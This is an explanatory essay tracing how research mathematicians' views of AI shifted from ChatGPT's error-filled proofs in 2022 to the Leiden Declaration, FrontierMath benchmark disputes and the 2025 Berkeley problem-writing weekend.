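# How working mathematicians' expectations of AI shifted from 2022 to 2025

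## What mathematicians made of ChatGPT in 2022 and 2023

Between late 2022 and the end of 2025, many research mathematicians changed their minds about artificial intelligence (AI). OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and mathematicians who tried it soon collected its supposed proofs of false statements and refutations of true ones. Three years later, newer systems were surprising many in the field, and some mathematicians had revised forecasts that gave specific dates. The size of the change depends on whose expectations one counts and what they expected at first.

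Students solve exercises whose answers are already known, whereas research mathematicians have to decide what to ask and guess what is true before looking for a proof. In a contribution to Silicon Reckoner's *Notes from the 2022 Fields Medal Symposium*, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, listed the skills that research involves, including formulating fruitful conjectures, finding the right intermediate results, constructing counterexamples, inventing theories, judging elegance and writing proofs that other people can follow. Davis doubted that machine learning in its current form would suit all of these tasks, because it needs large collections of data and a clear measure of success, neither of which is available for fruitful conjectures.

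ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained to predict text. Given a sequence of words or symbols, the model assigns a probability to each candidate for the next one, as the number theorist Kevin Buzzard (2024) explains in *Mathematical reasoning and the computer*. Nothing in that step checks whether the resulting sentence is true. A reasoning model is an LLM trained further, largely by reinforcement learning (rewarding attempts that succeed), to work through a problem in many steps before answering. The intermediate text it shows is called its reasoning trace. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 came out only in September 2024, so the mathematicians of 2023 were judging weaker models.

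A proof assistant is a different kind of software. In Lean, the one best known among mathematicians, a person writes a proof as code, and the computer checks every step and rejects any proof with a gap. Somebody still has to supply the ideas.

### The argument before the chatbots

Mathematicians were arguing about machines before ChatGPT, and much of the argument was about proof assistants. In *Can Computers Be Mathematicians?* (June 2022), Quanta Magazine interviewed Buzzard about the effort to translate mathematics into a language that computers can process. A month later, a team finished using Lean to check a theorem by Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze. Buzzard (2023) recounts in *Will computers prove theorems?* that Scholze had set the challenge because he wanted to be completely sure of the result.

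The Fields Institute in Toronto holds symposia in honour of winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest prizes in mathematics, and the talks normally celebrate the winner's own work. Akshay Venkatesh, a 2018 medallist, proposed a discussion of technology instead. "We have enough math talks," Venkatesh said, according to Skuse in *OK Google, Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The Fields Institute's *Public Opening of the 2022 Fields Medal Symposium* gives the theme as "The Changing Face of Mathematical Research" and the dates as 17 to 19 October 2022, six weeks before ChatGPT was released. Venkatesh had already written an essay about an imaginary machine called Alephzero. *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?* quotes a passage in which the machine "teaches itself high school and college mathematics" and then keeps going.

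The replacement view is the expectation that AI will come to do mathematical research without people, while the assistant view is that AI will help while people keep directing the research. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at the Collège de France who was trying to program computers to find proofs as people do, was already taking replacement seriously in 2022. In G-Research's *An interview with Sir Timothy Gowers* (2023), which dates from that year, he said that computers might in the extreme put mathematicians out of business, and that estimates of when ranged from 10 to 200 years.

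Other mathematicians were less curious about ChatGPT, and some of their scorn may have predated it. Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney, who had used neural networks in research, wrote in the notes that Silicon Reckoner collected after the symposium that some mathematicians had always seemed "unnecessarily dismissive" of computation.

The next large gathering was a workshop at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), on 13 to 17 February 2023, with the Fields medallist Terence Tao as lead organiser. Chatbots were all over the news by then, but the overview on the host institute's page, IPAM's *Machine Assisted Proofs*, starts with proof assistants, automated reasoning and computer algebra, and comes to machine learning afterwards. *How will AI change mathematics?* (Castelvecchi, 2023), a report on the workshop in *Nature*, quotes Marijn Heule, one of the organisers: "Most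 mathematicians are completely unaware of these opportunities." His remark suggests that the typical mathematician of early 2023 had no worked-out opinion to revise.

Those who did have opinions disagreed about what machines would still lack. Gowers had argued in Toronto that computers would need to judge what is interesting and worth proving to get good at proving theorems, and that one might teach them objective signs of it, such as whether a small statement covers many special cases. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thought mathematicians' jobs were safe until AI could extract abstract concepts from concrete information. Mitchell thought AI might be able to prove theorems, but that finding the abstractions behind them was much harder. Erika Abraham of RWTH Aachen was even less worried, saying that the intelligence lies in the programmer. Mitchell, Abraham and Heule are computer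 scientists, and only three of the eight people Castelvecchi quotes are mathematicians. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *A.I. Is Coming for Mathematics, Too* quotes the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, who saw AI as an assistant and said the question was "What can machines do for us, not what will machines do to us."

### What ChatGPT could and could not prove

Most early evidence about ChatGPT's mathematical ability was anecdotal. In *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT*, Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues (2023) set out to replace it with a benchmark, a fixed set of problems for scoring and comparing models. They gave each of 709 prompts to two versions of ChatGPT, dated 9 and 30 January 2023. They also tried a few reworded prompts and gave a sample of 170 prompts to GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March. Team members, whose mathematical training ranged from master's degrees to professorships,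 made 1,636 ratings of the answers by hand.

The team gave an answer a 1 if it missed the question, a 2 if it addressed the question but was entirely wrong, a 3 if it was partly correct, a 4 if it was mostly correct and a 5 if it was completely correct. They set the pass mark at 3.5, halfway between 2 and 5.

| Kind of task | Prompts | ChatGPT, 9 January version | GPT-4, on the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
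| Exercises from university textbooks | 130 | Best on simple set theory and logic, much worse elsewhere | Pass, except on one chapter of functional analysis |
| Filling gaps in proofs | 162 | Mostly above 3.5, with erratic algebra | Pass |
| Olympiad-style problems | 101 | Three quarters of answers rated 2, a single 4, no 5 | Fail |
| Integrals | 100 | Average 2.51 | Average 3.50 |
| Competition problems from the MATH dataset | 138 | 29% perfect | 70% perfect |
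| Recalling definitions and named theorems | 78 | Average 4.30 at naming an object from its description | Pass |

The first version averaged 3.20 overall, and the second, which OpenAI had advertised as better at mathematics, averaged 3.29. GPT-4 averaged 4.15. Frieder and colleagues concluded that the models performed "well below the level of a graduate student" overall, and advised anyone hoping to pass a graduate exam with ChatGPT to copy from an average classmate instead.

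One of their prompts was an exercise from Walter Rudin's *Functional Analysis*, to prove that if two sets A and B in a topological vector space are compact, then so is A + B. In a topological vector space, points can be added and scaled, and both operations are continuous, meaning that small changes in the inputs make small changes in the result. A + B is the set of all sums a + b, with a from A and b from B. A set is compact if every collection of open sets that covers it contains a finite number of sets that also cover it. In the plane, a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary.

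ChatGPT answered that the statement was false in general. As a counterexample, it gave a horizontal segment, A = [−1, 1] × {0}, and a vertical one, B = {0} × [−1, 1]. It correctly computed their sum as the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], but then claimed that the square is not compact. The square is compact because it is bounded and contains its edges, so the supposed counterexample is an instance of the theorem.

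The correct proof is short. The set A × B of pairs (a, b) is compact because a product of two compact sets is compact. Addition, which sends (a, b) to a + b, is continuous by the definition of the space. A continuous map sends compact sets to compact sets, so A + B, the image of A × B under addition, is compact.

The answer got a 2. Yet Frieder and colleagues include among ChatGPT's best answers a correct proof of a very similar exercise, that the sum of two "balanced" sets is balanced (a set is balanced if, for every point x in it, it also contains λx whenever |λ| ≤ 1). That proof only requires writing out the definition. Readers couldn't tell good answers from bad ones by their tone, because ChatGPT almost never expressed doubt, even when it was completely wrong.

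The verdict fits ChatGPT better than it fits GPT-4. The 709 prompts came in 17 files, and GPT-4 passed on 15 of the files, sometimes barely and with only ten sampled prompts per file. A mathematician who formed an opinion in January had seen a quite different tool from one who waited until April. The team was aware of this. According to a University of Oxford account of the project, the preprint was out within about two months of ChatGPT's release, and the project aimed partly to design a better benchmark that would outlast an "ephemeral" model.

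### Wrong answers that helped

Frieder and colleagues allowed no follow-up questions, unlike the way people usually work with a colleague. In a January 2023 tweet that they cite, Gowers described a looser approach he had already tried. He sketched the main steps of a proof for ChatGPT and had it work out the rest. He wrote that the result "wasn't bad" and that, although the model's ridiculous mistakes were amusing, "it's more interesting to find out what it can do well."

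Gowers then joined a study of this, *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (Collins, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). People from undergraduates to professors discussed undergraduate theorems with three models, without being told the models' names, and rated each reply from 0 to 6 for correctness and for helpfulness. Over 261 exchanges, the two ratings mostly rose and fell together. But one GPT-4 reply scored 2 for correctness, meaning several critical errors, and 4 for helpfulness, because it contained the outline of a correct proof and named the theorem that the proof needed. Other replies were entirely correct but not very helpful, for instance because they rambled.

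Tao (2023) described much the same experience in *Embracing change and resetting expectations*, an essay dated 12 June. He wrote that an LLM's answer in research mathematics often turned out to be "nonsense when inspected closely". Worse, experts could no longer recognise a hopeless argument by its style and had to read it line by line. But even the nonsense often mentioned relevant concepts, and an expert could sometimes repair it into a correct and original argument. Tao was already giving GPT-4 the opening pages of a new preprint to get questions that an expert in the audience might ask.

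In the same essay, Tao predicted that the AI of 2026 would be a "trustworthy co-author" of research mathematics if people used it properly and combined it with proof checkers, internet search and symbolic mathematics software. This was the most ambitious version of the view that AI would assist mathematicians rather than replace them, and Tao held it even though he had just called much of the current output nonsense. In May 2026, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) described progress as "astoundingly fast", in many cases with general-purpose models that had no special mathematical training.

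### How much of this was dismissal?

Buzzard comes closest to being dismissive. In *Bangalore talk on LLM+ITP*, an online discussion among Lean users in April 2023, Buzzard (2023) reported being "still very much a skeptic" and baffled by the fuss, but acknowledged having put only three queries to any such system. One was a request for a proof that infinitely many primes end in 7, which is true but hard to prove. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes by building a new number from any given list of primes and taking a prime factor of it, which cannot be on the list. ChatGPT adapted this argument, but it fails here because a number ending in 7 need not have a prime factor ending in 7; for example, 57 is 3 × 19. Buzzard, in *Mathematics and the computer*, called the result "a disaster". ChatGPT also gave a proof that infinitely many even numbers end in 7, although none do.

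There was a serious argument behind the mockery. A small change to a problem in number theory can make it much harder. Mathematicians found all the rational solutions of x⁴ + y⁴ = 16 in the 1700s, but those of x⁴ + y⁴ = 17 only in the late 1990s. A machine that reasons by analogy with known proofs should therefore not get far. Buzzard also saw no reason for fast progress to continue, because in mathematics a new insight brings a burst of results, and progress slows once people have taken it as far as it will go.

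The replies were split, though hardly anyone defended the models of the time. Jason Rute called them "mostly crap on mathematics" but in the same message expected that much of what seemed impossible that year would soon seem normal. Daniel Selsam gave a "pretty high probability" to some later GPT model solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for the strongest school-age problem solvers, without a proof assistant. Selsam conceded that the only evidence was the size of the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which was not rigorous. Siddhartha Gadgil thought Buzzard was measuring the wrong thing and should have asked whether people could get the models to produce enough sensible output.

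Even Buzzard's forecasts were milder than the jokes. In the abstract of a March 2023 talk, *Will computers prove theorems?*, Buzzard guessed that in ten years no machine would prove the Riemann hypothesis at the press of a button, but that machines giving people mathematical ideas were "not out of the question". In *Mathematical reasoning and the computer*, a survey finished that September, Buzzard put a gold medal at the IMO "at least a few years away" and expected LLMs to play a part in research one day if they kept improving at the same rate. By February 2025, Buzzard (2025) was apologising in a note on an online copy that the survey was "now rather out of date". Keith Devlin of Stanford likewise dismissed ChatGPT as "just glitz" and argued that LLMs would not replace mathematicians, but also guessed, in *How Will the New AI Impact Mathematics Research?*, that they would soon give valuable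 help with major open problems.

"Dismissal" is a fair word for what these mathematicians thought of ChatGPT as a prover of theorems, and on the evidence of January 2023 they were right, but it doesn't describe what they expected next. Their view of how far a language model could go by itself was more open to doubt. Buzzard found it "really hard to imagine" one going much further without a proof assistant to catch its errors, and the trustworthy co-author Tao expected would also rely on a proof checker.

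It is harder to tell whether the rest of the profession agreed. More than two years after the Toronto symposium, Skuse wrote that those who thought AI was all hype were "no longer the dominant voices". This implies that they once were, but it is a writer's impression rather than a count. Nearly everyone quoted from these months was already interested in computers and proof. They number a couple of dozen at most, while the American Mathematical Society has roughly 30,000 members. The society's advisory group on AI had to answer to that much wider constituency.

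## What mathematical societies said, and the Seattle meeting of January 2025

The American Mathematical Society (AMS) took a position on AI before it had an advisory group on the subject, and three months before ChatGPT came out. In *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence with Mathematics* (2022), a leaflet for Congress dated 18 August, its government relations office asked for legislation and steady funding for the National Science Foundation. Most of the argument is about what mathematics can do for AI. For example, a program that reads digits might mistake the 35 on a speed-limit sign for 85, and working out when a system trained in one setting will be reliable in another is a mathematical problem. A shorter passage covers what AI can do for mathematics. Machine learning had already helped people find new results, including one in knot theory, and the AMS thought AI could enhance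 "human scientific ingenuity" rather than replace it.

The document presents AI as an assistant to mathematicians. Its purpose was to persuade Congress to fund mathematical research, so the society had little reason to add that machines might one day do mathematicians' work.

### Rules and questions, 2023 and 2024

In February 2023 the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, declared that an AI tool cannot be the author of a paper because it can't take responsibility for the work, declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright. The American Mathematical Society's Committee on Publications adopted the statement, which makes up the society's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Authors have to disclose which tool they used and how, and they are responsible for everything in the manuscript, including the parts a tool produced. The reasons for ruling out AI authorship don't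 depend on how good the tool is at mathematics.

Other institutions mostly discussed how mathematicians would have to adapt. In June 2023 the US National Academies held a workshop called "Artificial Intelligence to Assist Mathematical Reasoning", and *Roles for Stakeholders* (2023) describes its closing panel. Dimitri Shlyakhtenko, speaking for the institute that had hosted the UCLA workshop in February, wanted proof assistants in undergraduate or even high school courses if they became common in research, so that the subject would stay accessible. He also wanted the profession to give better recognition to large collaborations. Gunnar Carlsson, for the AMS, complained that the slowness of mathematical journals discouraged mathematicians from engaging with AI. Brendan Hassett, who directs a research institute at Brown University, pointed out that courses with new software would require training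 for the teachers, whereas many people can teach the traditional pure mathematics courses because these have hardly changed in decades. Heather Macbeth of Fordham University, the moderator, concluded that mathematicians needed new approaches alongside the traditional ones.

Michael Harris, a Columbia University mathematician who writes the newsletter Silicon Reckoner, objected that one of the workshop's speakers came from Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor for the US military and intelligence agencies. According to the New York Times article *A.I. Is Coming for Mathematics, Too*, Harris was troubled that the goals of the technology and defence industries might conflict with those of research mathematicians. Three years later he helped write a declaration on the subject.

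Bryna Kra of Northwestern University, then president of the American Mathematical Society (AMS), convened its advisory group on AI in 2023, with Akshay Venkatesh as chair. The charge in the AMS's *Advisory Group on Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical Community* makes the group an ad hoc body with a two-year term to examine AI in research, publishing and education, and its effects on the community. The AMS's *Advisory Group On Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical Community Past Members* lists eleven people for 2023, including Kra, Carlsson, Macbeth, Emily Riehl, Joseph Silverman and two AMS executives, Karen Saxe and Robert Harington.

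Harington, who runs the society's publishing and was a member of the group, described its task in October 2023 on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing. It was "to frame questions" that the society's existing committees would then study. As a publisher, he was concerned that models absorb retracted papers along with sound ones, that nobody can remove a paper from a model afterwards, and that models might not credit the people whose work they use. Referees are hard to find when a proof can run to 100 pages, and he thought AI might help by checking proofs automatically. He also took it for granted that AI would replace people in general in much of what they do, writing of its "undoubted future ability to overtake many of our functions", but he set that aside to deal with the present.

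None of this appears in what the society told Congress three months later. In *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence with Mathematics*, a white paper dated 23 January 2024, Carlsson and Saxe (2024) noted a "distinct acceleration" over the past year, especially in LLMs. But their section on what AI can do for mathematics repeats the 2022 leaflet almost word for word, including the sentence about enhancing human ingenuity rather than replacing it. The examples, such as removing noise from images and analysing differential equations, are also the old ones, and none involves a chatbot. The white paper was written to inform a new leaflet for Congress of the same title (American Mathematical Society, 2024), which repeats the sentence about human ingenuity without the word "scientific".

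Saxe was the contact for both leaflets, and her office most likely reused the passage because it still served its purpose, not as a considered verdict on ChatGPT. Carlsson and Saxe's additions were mostly about getting mathematicians into AI. They wanted mathematicians to work directly with data, join projects early enough to help formulate the problems, and hear more about AI research through workshops and videos.

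According to the American Mathematical Society's *AMS Committee on Science Policy (CSP)*, the advisory group wrote papers for most of the society's policy committees and meant them as "living documents" that the committees would keep up to date. By July 2024 the papers covered education, publishing, equity and the profession. The education paper deals with ethics and the curriculum, and the publishing paper with peer review, research integrity and copyright. The paper on the profession is titled "Questions artificial intelligence raises for the mathematics profession", in keeping with the group's charge. The AMS was thus more definite with Congress than with its members, to whom it mainly posed questions.

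### Seattle, January 2025

Kra also chose the theme "We Decide Our Future: Mathematics in the Age of AI" for the next Joint Mathematics Meetings (JMM), the large January conference that the AMS hosts with partner organisations. The meeting, held in Seattle from 8 to 11 January 2025, had 5,444 mathematicians and 3,272 talks, according to The New York Times' *In Seattle, a Convergence of 5,444 Mathematical Minds* (2025). Kra told the newspaper that she intended the theme as a "wake-up call", which suggests she thought many colleagues weren't yet paying attention. She also asked what it would mean to have AI as a co-author, which the society's publishing rule forbids.

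The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the fullest first-hand account of the AI talks in Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025). He went to many of them because the programme had little on his own field. The title comes from a slide in Lev Reyzin's talk for mathematicians on problems in AI. On the slide, Reyzin paraphrased a colleague named Telgarsky as saying that proofs are "amenable to chess techniques" and that our days are numbered.

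A chess program can improve by playing enormous numbers of games because the rules settle which moves are legal and who has won. Mathematics is similar in that a proof assistant can check definitively whether a proof is correct, so a program can search for proofs and learn from its successes without anyone marking its work. One of Fortnow's readers pointed out that AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for competition problems, grew out of the company's chess-playing program. The similarity doesn't extend to choosing what to prove. Another reader knew of a case in which someone had solved a conjecture exactly as stated, though the statement was nothing like what its author had intended, and thought AI might do the same.

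Fortnow thought AI had made progress on competition problems but had "only played minor roles" in finding new ideas for theorems. The mathematicians he met were worried about the next stage. They wondered who would get the credit if an AI system found the critical step in a publishable proof, and what problems supervisors should give PhD students if AI was stronger than a typical student. Fortnow expected journals to receive floods of papers that prove new but dull theorems. He also expected some mathematicians to use AI like an army of graduate students and make significant progress on major open problems. One mathematician consoled himself that universities would still need people to teach the courses, but Fortnow cautioned against being so sure.

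These worries are about correct proofs, unlike mathematicians' complaints in early 2023 that ChatGPT's proofs were wrong. Fortnow, who had sat on a panel about peer review, looked forward to a time when authors would have to verify a proof with software such as Lean before submitting it, leaving referees to judge whether the result was worth publishing. One of his readers wrote that, in their experience, AI was useless for anything beyond "bad art and platitudes". Fortnow replied to another that mathematicians would need only an AI as good as a strong PhD student, and that this was "getting close".

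Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the harshest assessment of AI at the Seattle meeting. He drew laughter when he told the audience that the current state of machine learning "sucks" and that it couldn't reproduce what a cat can do, let alone a mathematician. He argued for systems with a model of the world that lets them predict the consequences of their actions and so plan ahead. But his lecture was about human-level AI in general, and a machine that is worse than a cat at getting around a room may still be good at proofs, so his remark is of limited use as a forecast for mathematics.

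Deirdre Haskell, the director of the Fields Institute, liked LeCun's reminder that today's methods are only one possible kind of AI. She was already convinced that mathematicians should use AI, and planned to write the equivalent of a textbook in a theorem-proving program so that AI systems could build on its results. Kenny Banks, an undergraduate, doubted that computers would ever find the same things interesting as people do. He regretted that he hadn't been able to fit any AI talks into his schedule.

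Banks may have been a more typical visitor than Fortnow. Apart from AI, The New York Times reported on sixty-sided dice, a denim skirt patterned after hyperbolic geometry, and the number of ways to arrange circles in a plane. A society's president can set a theme, but speakers and audiences continue with their own mathematics. The theme did not obviously draw a crowd, either. The American Mathematical Society's *Welcome to JMM 2025* gave an estimate of 6,000 or more attendees, but attendance fell several hundred short.

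Smaller meetings had included AI before Seattle, and it stayed on the programme afterwards. *Artificial intelligence and mathematics research* (Im and Shaska, 2026) collects the proceedings of an AMS session held in Milwaukee in April 2024. At JMM 2026, in Washington, one session dealt with the mathematics of making AI robust, explainable and safe, according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Joint Mathematics Meetings 2026*. Duke University's *JMM 2026 Conference Report* (2026), written by a student who attended, emphasises cancelled research grants instead. It mentions AI chiefly because the student gave an impromptu talk on medical devices that use it. The report reflects one political science major's choice of sessions from a very large programme, but it shows that mathematicians had worries other than AI in January 2026.

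### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025 about 60 people from ten countries spent a week at the Lorentz Center in Leiden discussing machines and mathematical research. The five organisers, including Venkatesh, described the week in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues, 2026). Some participants were glad to hand the tedious parts of writing proofs to a computer, while others felt that those parts might be essential to the craft. They also disagreed about whether research and teaching should include more computer-checked proofs or fewer.

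The organisers were much less definite than the AMS had been about whether AI would replace mathematicians. They wrote that they did not know "if, when, or to what extent" AI would surpass people at clearly defined tasks such as producing formal proofs, and that it was well past time to think about what would follow. They suggested teaching students to pose problems and criticise arguments as well as solve exercises. They also wanted universities to build their own open software, so that mathematicians would depend less on any one company. They called for a statement of ethical principles, which a group at the workshop had already begun to draft.

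Sixteen of the participants, including Harris, Kra and the anthropologist Rodrigo Ochigame, drafted the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology convened the group. The drafting took eight months, and Ochigame told Scientific American that it was "a long, arduous process", with more debate than any other text so short that he had worked on (*Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*). The declaration was published on 2 June 2026.

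The drafters ask mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, take full responsibility for the correctness of what they publish, and look for earlier work that an AI system may have used without citing it. They do not ask for a ban. They want mathematical organisations to insist on peer review and to oppose the use of papers as training data without the authors' consent. They also want governments to regulate the AI industry and pay for public computing facilities, and they want companies that work with mathematicians to keep to the standards of academic research.

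Several of these points were familiar. Harington had raised attribution and training data in 2023, and the rule that only people can be authors dated from about the same time. The new fear is that mathematicians will lose the ability to decide for themselves which questions matter. The drafters explain that companies want mathematics because automatic checking lets developers train a model on vast numbers of problems, in the hope that the skill will carry over to general reasoning. Companies may then favour problems that suit their machines over problems that experts consider deep. Universities are short of money, so mathematicians may accept partnerships with companies on unequal terms.

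In January 2024 Carlsson and Saxe wanted more mathematicians working on AI, and sooner. The Leiden drafters warn mathematicians to choose their partners carefully, to withdraw from harmful work if necessary, and to consider whether protecting their values is worth a delay in getting a result. Part of the difference is genre, since people write optimistically when requesting funding and with alarm when drafting a declaration. But Kra took part in both efforts, so the change is hard to attribute to different people being involved. In 2022 the AMS had already regretted that AI researchers were leaving universities for industry. By 2026 the drafters feared that mathematics itself was moving there too.

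These groups share so many members that their documents aren't independent evidence of what the profession thinks. Carlsson spoke for the AMS at the National Academies, sat on the advisory group and wrote its white paper on science policy. Kra convened that group, set the theme for the Seattle meeting and helped draft the Declaration. Venkatesh led the group and co-organised the Leiden meeting.

The International Mathematical Union endorsed the Leiden Declaration on the day it appeared, as its secretary general told member organisations in *The IMU endorses the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Sorger, 2026). The executive committee of the European Mathematical Society declined to endorse it. In *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (European Mathematical Society, 2026), dated 5 August, the committee mentioned a wide range of views among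 mathematicians and in its own discussions, and asked for more attention to the opportunities. Bachman objected in *The Leiden Declaration* that AI-generated proofs would probably soon multiply faster than human ones, which might dilute the credit for human work whatever anyone did, and that none of the recommendations dealt with this problem.

At one point the Declaration's website showed 2,616 signatories. That is a large number for a text about professional conduct, but the signatories were self-selected, and nobody knows how many others read it and disagreed. After OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, a group of Fields medallists published a statement about a "severe misalignment" between AI companies and mathematicians. Weinreich (2026) reports in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, an essay against any use of AI in the field, that the statement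 had 8,000 signatories within weeks.

Readers can also infer little from a signature about what the signer expects AI to do. Weinreich thought that the Declaration left its signatories "generous room for interpretation", and the people who praised it in the press release on Silicon Reckoner (2026) view AI differently. Peter Scholze works on his ideas without AI and avoids reading text it has generated. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the International Mathematical Union's publishing committee, sees "fantastic possibilities" in AI as a research assistant if it is used honestly. The drafters warn both that companies exaggerate what their products can do and that automation may permanently destroy part of mathematicians' understanding of their field, and a mathematician could sign because of either fear.

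## The Berkeley meeting of May 2025

At the Seattle meeting, some mathematicians discussed an offer from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, to pay for hard mathematics problems. Aravind Asok, a mathematician at the University of Southern California, recalls in *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update* (2025) that many people who had never heard of Epoch AI either didn't believe the offer or had no interest in the money. To collect problems faster, Epoch AI invited mathematicians to write them together in Berkeley, California, over the weekend of 17 and 18 May 2025. The weekend produced the best-known story of AI surprising mathematicians, but Asok, who worked with the models there, describes a less dramatic event.

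### FrontierMath and its funding

The problems were for FrontierMath, a benchmark that Epoch AI launched in November 2024. Its problems are unpublished so that models can't have learned the solutions from the internet. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* sorts them by difficulty. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. The first three tiers originally had 300 problems and Tier 4 had 50, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. A model can reason at length and run programs before it submits a short piece of code that returns its answer, often a whole number. It gets a point for a correct answer, whatever its reasoning. The best of the first models tested solved fewer than 2% of the problems.

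In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new reasoning model, o3, had solved 25% of the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark. A dispute broke out in January 2025, when mathematicians learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had barred its developer, Epoch AI, from saying so until the o3 announcement. Roughly 100 mathematicians had worked on the problems, and some did not know OpenAI was involved. Critics argued that some contributors would have refused to help an AI company. OpenAI could also see most of the problems and solutions, which made its scores look suspect.

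By the time of the Berkeley meeting, Epoch AI had stated on the event's website that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to all of it except a held-out set. Later results show no sign that this access inflated scores on Tier 4. OpenAI has 28 of the tier's 48 private problems, with their solutions. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. The difference is not statistically significant, but training on the 28 problems would have tended to raise the model's score on them relative to the other 20.

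Scores were also hard to interpret. OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, whereas Epoch AI measured 11%, probably largely because OpenAI let the model reason for much longer. In the March 2025 essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a former IMO silver medallist found that o3-mini did worse on school competition problems than the medallist had in ninth grade. The essay's explanation is that problems with numerical answers often need only familiar ideas and careful calculation, while mathematicians mostly care about proofs.

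### The rules of the weekend

The participants met in Berkeley to finish Tier 4. Epoch AI expected each to bring a problem based on a technique from their own research, then work with colleagues in the same field to make it harder until current models failed to solve it. They tested the problems on o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released a month earlier.

Asok lists three rules for the problems. The answer had to be definite and checkable by computer, such as a large whole number. It also had to be "guessproof", so that anyone who found it had almost certainly worked through the mathematics. A yes-or-no question would fail this rule. If the solution needed heavy computation, the problem's author had to supply programs that would produce the answer in under an hour on standard hardware.

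Research is rarely like this, and Asok notes that just knowing a problem can be solved may change everything. Most participants therefore saw their task as writing suitable problems rather than posing research problems. One geometer found it hard to write anything interesting within the rules.

The participants split into five groups, for number theory, analysis, algebraic geometry, combinatorics, and topology and geometry, and each field had a judge. Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium* names Ken Ono of the University of Virginia as the judge for number theory and Ravi Vakil of Stanford, president of the American Mathematical Society, as the judge for algebraic geometry. Participants received $1,500 plus travel and lodging, and an author earned $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini could not solve.

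### Ono's number theory problem

The public heard about the weekend mainly from Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. The magazine reported that by Saturday night Ono was frustrated because the model kept solving problems the group had hoped it couldn't solve. He gave it a problem he considered good for a PhD student, which he said experts "would recognize as an open question in number theory".

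Ono watched the model's reasoning trace for about ten minutes. In the first two, o4-mini found and went through the relevant literature. It then wrote that it would try a simpler "toy" version of the question first, to learn from it. A few minutes later it wrote that it was ready for the full problem, and after another five minutes it gave a solution that the magazine describes as correct. The solution ended with "No citation necessary because the mystery number was computed by me!"

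Mathematicians routinely start with a toy version themselves, and this kind of reasoning impressed Ono more than the answer did. "That's what a scientist does," he told the magazine. "That's frightening." Early on Sunday he alerted the other participants on the messaging app Signal.

Yang-Hui He of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, an early user of AI in mathematics, compared the model to "a very, very good graduate student" and thought it did even more. Ono said that LLMs were in some ways "already outperforming most of our best graduate students in the world". Both also worried that people would trust the model too much. Yang-Hui He joked that besides proof by induction and contradiction there is "proof by intimidation", in which someone speaks with such authority that nobody dares to object, and that o4-mini had mastered it.

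The group eventually found ten problems that the model could not solve. Live Science reprinted the article as *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting*, a headline that does not reflect that result. Scientific American disclosed that Ono was a freelance consultant to Epoch AI. He therefore had a stake in the benchmark's reputation, although Epoch AI also needed problems that o4-mini would fail to solve.

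### A less dramatic account

Asok published his account in July, with input from Ben Antieau, Greta Panova, Kyler Siegel, Vakil and Akshay Venkatesh. Not all of them were independent of Epoch AI. Vakil was one of the judges, and Panova was later a paid commentator for Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, a report on another company's model.

The disagreement over secrecy is mostly about tone. Scientific American called the meeting "clandestine" and reported that contributors had signed an agreement to communicate only through Signal, in case an LLM scanned their emails and learned the problems. Asok replied that Epoch AI had advertised the event on social media and that the agreement covered only information about the problems. An advertised meeting can still have confidential contents, but calling it secret makes it sound more sinister than it was.

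The accounts differ more on who was there. The magazine described thirty of the world's most renowned mathematicians, some from as far away as the UK. Asok writes that the vast majority came from California and that the participants were "a rather thin cross-section" of mathematicians with some interest in AI. Applicants sometimes had to submit a problem and do an interview first. Google DeepMind and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton ran another workshop, for which they tried to get a more random selection of mathematicians, but it received less press coverage. The surprise at Berkeley was real, but it came from people interested enough in AI to spend a weekend on it.

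Ono's phrase "open question" fits badly with the rules. An open question is one that nobody has answered, but the mathematicians who wrote the problems had to know the answers, and somebody had to know this one to call the model's solution correct. Perhaps Ono meant that the answer wasn't in the literature but that he could work it out or check it. The "mystery number" suggests he may instead have asked for one computable case of a broader unsolved question. For instance, a computer can quickly count the pairs of primes below a million that differ by two, but the count doesn't show whether there are infinitely many such pairs. Neither account states the problem, so nobody can settle this from the published record. It would be a mistake to cite the episode as a case of o4-mini solving an open problem in the usual sense.

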